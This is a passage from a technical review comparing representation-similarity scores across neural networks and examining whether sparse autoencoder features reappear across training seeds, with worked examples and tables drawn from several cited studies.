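If one model's distances were the square roots of the other's, for example, the models would agree on every ranking and every neighbour, but CKA would be below 1. Huh and colleagues claimed that models converge in their distances, but their evidence was agreement on nearest neighbours. The square-root example does not describe real models well, though. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, fitting an arbitrary increasing function between the two sets of squared distances explained almost no more of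 the variation than fitting a straight line. Most of the remaining disagreement could not be explained by any increasing function.

#### Neighbours at different scales

For mKNN, the strength of the test also depends on k relative to the number of inputs, m. With k fixed at 10, a larger set puts each input's nearest neighbours closer to it, so the score compares the models at shorter distances. Shi and colleagues measured this on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. For 15 pairs of vision and language models, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew. At equal values of k/m, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%.

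They conclude that the collapse Koepke and colleagues reported is at least partly a change of scale. This clarifies the earlier result more than it refutes it, since Koepke and colleagues had themselves said that a fixed k becomes a finer test as the dataset grows. The new measurements also confirm that the kind of model matters. Doubling the number of photographs reduced the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for versions of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different seeds.

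#### How calibration can reverse a trend

The objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the maximum over layers. With randomly paired inputs, mKNN has the same expected value, k/(m − 1), in every layer. The expected CKA is instead

√(D_A D_B)/(m − 1),

where D is the effective number of dimensions of a layer, (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances). In the earlier example, D is 2 for the whitened latents and 1.02 for the copy with one axis shrunk. A calibrated maximum therefore tends to have a threshold set by the layers with the most effective dimensions, even if the highest real score comes from other layers.

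Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.45 and 0.35. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Shi and colleagues found such effects in real models. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model.

| Language models | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
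| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In comparisons of only middle layers or only last layers, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether any layers agree more than they would by chance, but it is a poor measure of how agreement changes with size, because the amount subtracted also changes with size.

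This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't answer it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contain only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend became −0.88.

Another of their results also affects the neighbour scores. Huh and colleagues limited extreme coordinate values before comparing latents, because transformers have a few very large coordinates. This step depends on the choice of axes, so the resulting scores are no longer invariant to rotation. Without it, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. This result covers one model family at one depth, but a convergence claim should not depend on such a preprocessing detail.

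The best-supported conclusion is that vision and language models agree on broad groupings of inputs far more than chance would explain, but much less on close neighbours. It is still unclear whether their global geometry becomes more alike as the models get larger. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect agreement would not show that the models represent reality. For example, two models could share an internal state that responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, and their agreement would not settle whether that state represents "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse".

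### Scores against known factors

In simulations, researchers know the true factors and can score a representation against them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one latent, while R² uses all the latents together. Researchers also often report the disentanglement part of DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). To calculate it, they train a model to predict each factor from the latents and record how much each latent contributes. The score is 1 if every latent helps predict only one factor, and 0 if every latent contributes equally to predicting all of them.

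MCC suits tests of recovery up to reordering and rescaling, and a linear R² suits tests of recovery up to a linear map. Joshi and colleagues tested all three scores on artificial encoders, which they built by applying chosen maps to the factors, so training could not explain a misleading score.

#### Correlated factors

MCC can be close to 1 for mixed latents if the factors are correlated. Suppose an encoder outputs a + b and a + 2b for two factors with equal variance. If a and b are independent, the MCC is 0.80. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.98 for the same encoder, because a sum of two strongly correlated factors with positive weights correlates strongly with both. Joshi and colleagues found false positives of up to 0.97 from this effect. They state that the MCC for mixed latents approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1, but this fails if a latent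 cancels what the factors share. For an encoder that outputs a + b and a − b, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60.

DCI can instead be too low. It fell almost to zero for latents that were invertible linear mixtures of the factors, so it barely distinguished them from latents with no information. The correlation did not affect R², but R² is equally high for mixed and unmixed latents, so it cannot show that individual latents have a meaning.

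#### Dropped factors

An encoder that keeps one of ten independent factors and discards the rest can still have an MCC of 1, because MCC averages only over matched pairs. R² is proportional to the number of factors kept, so it would be about 0.1 here. Joshi and colleagues give conflicting results for DCI. Their overview figure shows a perfect score with nine of ten factors lost, but their detailed results show a steady decline.

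An encoder can drop a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. When one factor was the cube of another and the encoder dropped it, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1. But when the dropped factor depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores fell because the predictor had failed to learn the relation. None of the scores tested detected this kind of redundancy.

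#### Surplus dimensions

Encoders often have more latents than there are factors, and may spread one factor over several latents. An angle, for instance, is easy to represent by its sine and cosine, but neither alone determines it. MCC matches each factor with a single latent, so it was about 0.85 with two latents per factor and 0.65 with ten, even though every factor was fully recoverable. DCI correctly stayed near 1. But when the latents were linearly mixed, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to 0.80 with ten, which could make a mixed representation look disentangled.

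Surplus latents also make accidental matches more likely. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many latents as inputs, and warn against using MCC when the ratio of latents to inputs exceeds 0.1. But they also approximate the accidental correlation as √(2 ln m / n) for m latents and n inputs, which depends much more on n than on m and suggests that the ratio is the wrong guide. For 4,096 latents and 500 inputs, the ratio is about 8, but the formula gives a correlation of only 0.18. They also recommend reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size, which avoids this problem. R² stayed near zero for noise throughout, partly because it was computed on separate test data.

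The table summarises the uses and limits of the seven scores. All those that compare two models assume centred latents.

| Score | Maps it ignores | Known failure | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Invertible linear maps | High for unrelated latents when inputs are few | Does a linear map relate the two spaces? |
| Linear CKA | Orthogonal maps and uniform scaling | Insensitive to low-variance directions; chance level grows with effective dimension | Do both models give pairs of inputs similar dot products? |
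| Procrustes distance | Orthogonal maps | High-variance directions dominate | How far apart are the latents after the best rotation? |
| mKNN | Any change that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | Falls as the set grows if k is fixed | Do the models agree on neighbours at a stated scale? |
| MCC | Reordering and rescaling of latents | High for mixed latents if factors are correlated; misses dropped factors | Does one latent follow each factor? |
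| Linear R² | Invertible linear maps of the latents | Cannot detect mixing | Can a linear read-out recover the factors? |
| DCI | Reordering and rescaling of latents | Rises for mixed latents with surplus dimensions | Does each latent contribute to only one factor? |

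## Sparse autoencoders: different features from different seeds

The choice of coordinates also matters within a single trained network when researchers try to split its latent vectors into simpler parts. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for directions in the latent space that each represent one thing, such as percentages or legal citations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for such directions automatically. When SAEs are trained from different seeds, the network stays fixed and only the decomposition varies.

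An SAE approximates each latent vector x by

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K.

The unit vectors d₁, …, d_K are the features and form the dictionary D. The vector b is constant, and the code z has only a few nonzero entries. K is usually several times the dimension of x. For example, an SAE for GPT-2's 768-dimensional latent vectors may have 16,384 features.

An encoder, usually a single matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity, computes the code z from x. Early SAEs use ReLU and penalise the sum of the code's entries (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs instead keep the k largest entries and set the others to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error.

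### What sparsity settles

If codes did not have to be sparse, the dictionary would be largely arbitrary, because a change to the dictionary could compensate for any invertible linear map of the codes. Sparsity rules out most of these maps. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the code (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which has twice as many nonzero entries. The only invertible linear maps that never add nonzero entries are reorderings combined with rescaling. Unit-length features fix the scale and nonnegative codes fix the sign, so only the order remains free.

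A dictionary D with more features than the space has dimensions creates another problem, because different codes can produce the same vector. If two different codes with k nonzero entries each produce the same vector, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and D maps it to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k features is linearly independent, which is one form of the spark condition. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) adapt a theorem stating that if two dictionaries satisfy this condition and reconstruct the same data exactly, they must agree up to reordering and rescaling, provided the codes are varied enough.

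The theorem's data set contains k·C(K, k)² codes, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from K. That is 940,800 codes for 16 features with three active at a time, and far too many to collect for a real SAE. Far fewer may be enough in practice. With 50,000 simulated points of this kind, TopK SAEs found the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) connects the spark condition with the linear identifiability of classifiers. If a classifier's latents are an unknown linear mixture of sparse variables and the mixture satisfies the condition, sparse coding can recover the variables, even when they outnumber the latents.

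The condition fails when a subspace contains more features than it has dimensions. Three features in one plane, for example, are always linearly dependent. Even when the condition holds, two dictionaries can have almost the same loss. Suppose three features point along the axes of a three-dimensional space and are usually active together. Any other three independent directions can reconstruct the same vectors with three entries, though some may have to be negative. One of these directions could be (1, 1, 1)/√3, whose cosine with each axis is only 0.58. Inputs that activate just one or two of the original features give the axes a lower loss, but if such inputs are rare, the difference is small and the dictionary that training finds may depend on the seed.

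### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers matched features across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by dictionary direction and once by encoder weight vector. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

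By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. The distribution of cosines had two peaks, so most features had either a close partner or none. The share of features without a partner fell only slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features had no partner in any of the other eight.

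Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, had a consistency score of 0.80. They calculate the score by matching the two dictionaries one to one and averaging the absolute cosines of the pairs, so 0.80 does not mean that the runs share 80% of their features. If four features out of ten have a cosine of 1 with their partners and the other six have a cosine of 0.6, the average is 0.76, but only 40% pass a threshold of 0.7.

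Requiring the encoders to match as well can make an even larger difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used three seeds to train SAEs on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of the features had a counterpart with a dictionary cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

The choice of measure does not explain the whole disagreement, because 83% of the pairs in Song and colleagues' experiment had cosines above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and studied the residual stream rather than a feedforward layer's output. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so Paulo and Belrose's result is closer to what a researcher might get without such tuning.

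Both studies found that common features are generally more reproducible than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Their simulations suggest that dictionary size also affects reproducibility. With 80 true features and a dictionary of 160, the learned features matched the true ones well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched those from other runs less closely, at 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true feature, and different runs learned different sets. With 800 true features and a dictionary of only 80, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

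*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) found a much sharper decline in simulated data with 768 dimensions. The average cosine between a TopK SAE's features and the true ones was 0.98 with 3,072 features but only 0.18 with 12,288. The cosine also fell when some features were far more common than others. These effects may explain why some earlier simulation studies found that SAEs recover the true features and others found that they fail.

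### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the reproducibility of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 64 on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

p = (number of other SAEs with a feature at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95.

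This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75, and its distribution had two peaks. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and the researchers call these stable. About 10% reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and they call these unstable. The remaining 38% were spread across the range in between.

The type of SAE changed these shares considerably. JumpReLU, in the table below, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

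| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

These results agree with Paulo and Belrose that ReLU SAEs are more reproducible than TopK ones, although the ReLU SAE reconstructs the latents less accurately. Song and colleagues found the opposite order after tuning each type for consistency, so neither type is always more reproducible. JumpReLU explains almost as much variance as TopK with about a third as many unstable features, so good reconstruction does not require as much instability as TopK shows. Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

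#### What happens when features are removed

To test how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set features to zero and measured the effect. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still reduced explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The language model's next-token loss showed the same pattern when they replaced its latents with the altered reconstructions.

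Stable and unstable features also differed in what they represented. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features but only 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features but 32% of stable ones. For example, an unstable feature might respond to a fragment of a word, and a stable one to a grammatical construction. The removal experiment shows that unstable features contribute little to one SAE's reconstructions on average, but the information they carry could still be important for some tasks, since a rare feature can matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active.

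#### Different features in the same subspace

The unstable features of SAEs from different runs seem to lie in the same subspace but point in different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues took the directions along which one SAE's unstable features varied most and found that they accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as for those of the original.

This subspace is large. The unstable features had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses) of 59% to 65% of the full dimension, which is over 450 dimensions in GPT-2. The stable features had an effective rank of about 80%. Part of the difference may come from the number of features, because the unstable group is only about a fifth as large and a smaller set of random vectors also has a lower effective rank. The similarity between seeds is therefore more convincing evidence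 than the low rank.

A simulation shows how a shared subspace can produce unstable features. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. With eight features active at a time, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this, because four directions spaced 90 degrees apart come within 45 degrees of every direction in the plane, and the cosine of that angle (0.707) is just high enough to count as a match. The learned features must therefore have covered the plane unevenly or mixed in directions from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the simulation demonstrates a possible mechanism, not the cause of every unstable feature in a language model.

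Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary were more stable in TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. They had expected the opposite, because many neighbouring directions should leave more freedom to rotate. A feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary was the best single predictor of whether it would reappear. This does not seem to be because crowded features have more chances to find a match. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. Having many features that point in similar directions therefore does not fully explain the ambiguity within subspaces.

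Together, this measure and five others from the same training run, including how often and how strongly a feature is active, distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87. Researchers can thus estimate which features will reappear in other runs without having to train more SAEs, although Lim and colleagues excluded features that reappeared in only some runs from this test.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

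Even if two SAEs learn identical dictionaries, they may describe the same input with different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with a dictionary like the following. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and two features may be active at once. The vector (1.4, 1.4) is then 1.4 times the first feature plus 1.4 times the second, and also the sum of the third and fourth. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, but they share no active features.

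The training objective of a TopK SAE does not distinguish between the two codes. An L1 penalty is lower for the second, whose entries add up to 2 instead of 2.8. This may be one reason ReLU SAEs are often more reproducible.

Their definition of an identifiable SAE therefore requires both the dictionary and the codes to agree between runs, up to a signed permutation and a small error. For the codes to be unique, features that occur together must be sufficiently distinct. The restricted isometry property expresses this by requiring that

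(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, where δ is less than 1. In the example, subtracting one code from the other gives (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), which D maps to zero, so the property fails.

Checking every combination of features is impossible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues' approximate version takes two inputs and requires the inequality only for codes that use the features active on either one. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this version and reconstruct their inputs accurately, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof also assumes that the codes are varied enough, for example that no two features always occur together. When they formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, they found that one of these assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

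#### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways:

- AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. The dictionary then no longer needs separate features for opposite directions.
- A penalty makes features that are likely to be active together more nearly perpendicular.
- An encoder with five steps, instead of one, revises the code repeatedly.

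On simulated data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, the three changes together made the SAEs almost perfectly reproducible. The overlap between two runs' codes, measured as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either, rose from 0.11 to 0.997.

The results on real networks were mixed. The table shows the effect of adding the changes one after another to SAEs with 4,096 features and k = 40. DINOv2 is the vision model from the comparisons with language models.

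| SAE | Error, Pythia-160M | Dictionary cosine, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Dictionary cosine, DINOv2 | Code overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The standard TopK SAE has a dictionary cosine of 0.81 on Pythia, about the level Song and colleagues describe as high consistency. Yet its overlap of 0.40 means only about 23 of the 40 features active on an input have their partners active in the other run. AbsTopK, the most effective change on Pythia, raises that number to about 31. Adding the penalty reduces the overlap again on Pythia, but it helps on DINOv2. The five-step encoder reconstructs both networks' latents best but gives the least overlap. Nelson and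 colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation.

They also used a separate sparse-coding algorithm to recover codes from the trained dictionaries. On Pythia, the AbsTopK codes recovered this way overlapped by only 0.40, compared with 0.63 for those from the trained encoders. Much of AbsTopK's gain therefore seems to come from the encoders selecting similar codes, rather than from dictionaries that allow only one good code.

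Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with an optimisation that finds the code for each input. Their method then updates the dictionary, and it discourages similar features from being active together. Across two vision and two language models, it improved the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6% and of codes by 35.9% over the average of six SAE methods. Better codes can therefore improve reproducibility on real networks too, even though the five-step encoder did not. The method takes more computation, because it runs an optimisation for every input instead of a single pass through an encoder.

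Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler remedy, an L2 penalty on the weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of active features that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, the penalty also reduced the number of active features from 16,384 to about 1,700. By these figures, the number of features that passed rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the improvement comes from a smaller effective dictionary.

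### Are the features real units of the network?

One reading of these results is that SAEs imperfectly discover the units a network uses. The best evidence for this is the stable features, which reappear in almost every run and account for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and very few of those features were stable, so stability is not just a product of the SAE's training procedure. Automatic descriptions are a weaker test, because features from the random network could still receive high scores.

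However, a feature can be stable without being a real unit, just as PCA's axes for the discs were reproducible but wrong. All SAEs are trained to produce sparse codes, and this shared objective may be why their features match. Most of the comparisons also used the same training data order, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge probably makes features easier to match.

Paulo and Belrose prefer to see SAE features as a useful way of dividing up the latent space rather than a list of what the network uses. The effect of dictionary size supports this view. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a single feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may become separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. Even if both dictionaries were perfectly stable across seeds, the number of features would still depend on the size the researcher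 chose.

Song and colleagues reply that even if a decomposition is only meant to be useful, it is worth more when its parts are reproducible, because other researchers can then check and reuse the descriptions. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's position. The reproducible subspaces suggest that some of the network's units may also be groups of dimensions with no preferred axes. In that case, a claim about the subspace could hold across runs even though a claim about one feature would not.

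The current evidence favours treating an SAE as one approximate decomposition, as Barez and colleagues recommend, and giving more weight to features that reappear across seeds. An unstable feature can still be useful for work with one particular SAE. Treating a dictionary as a complete inventory of the network's features would be the clearest mistake. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only the second dictionary could have concluded that the network did not represent such citations, although both SAEs were trained on the same network.
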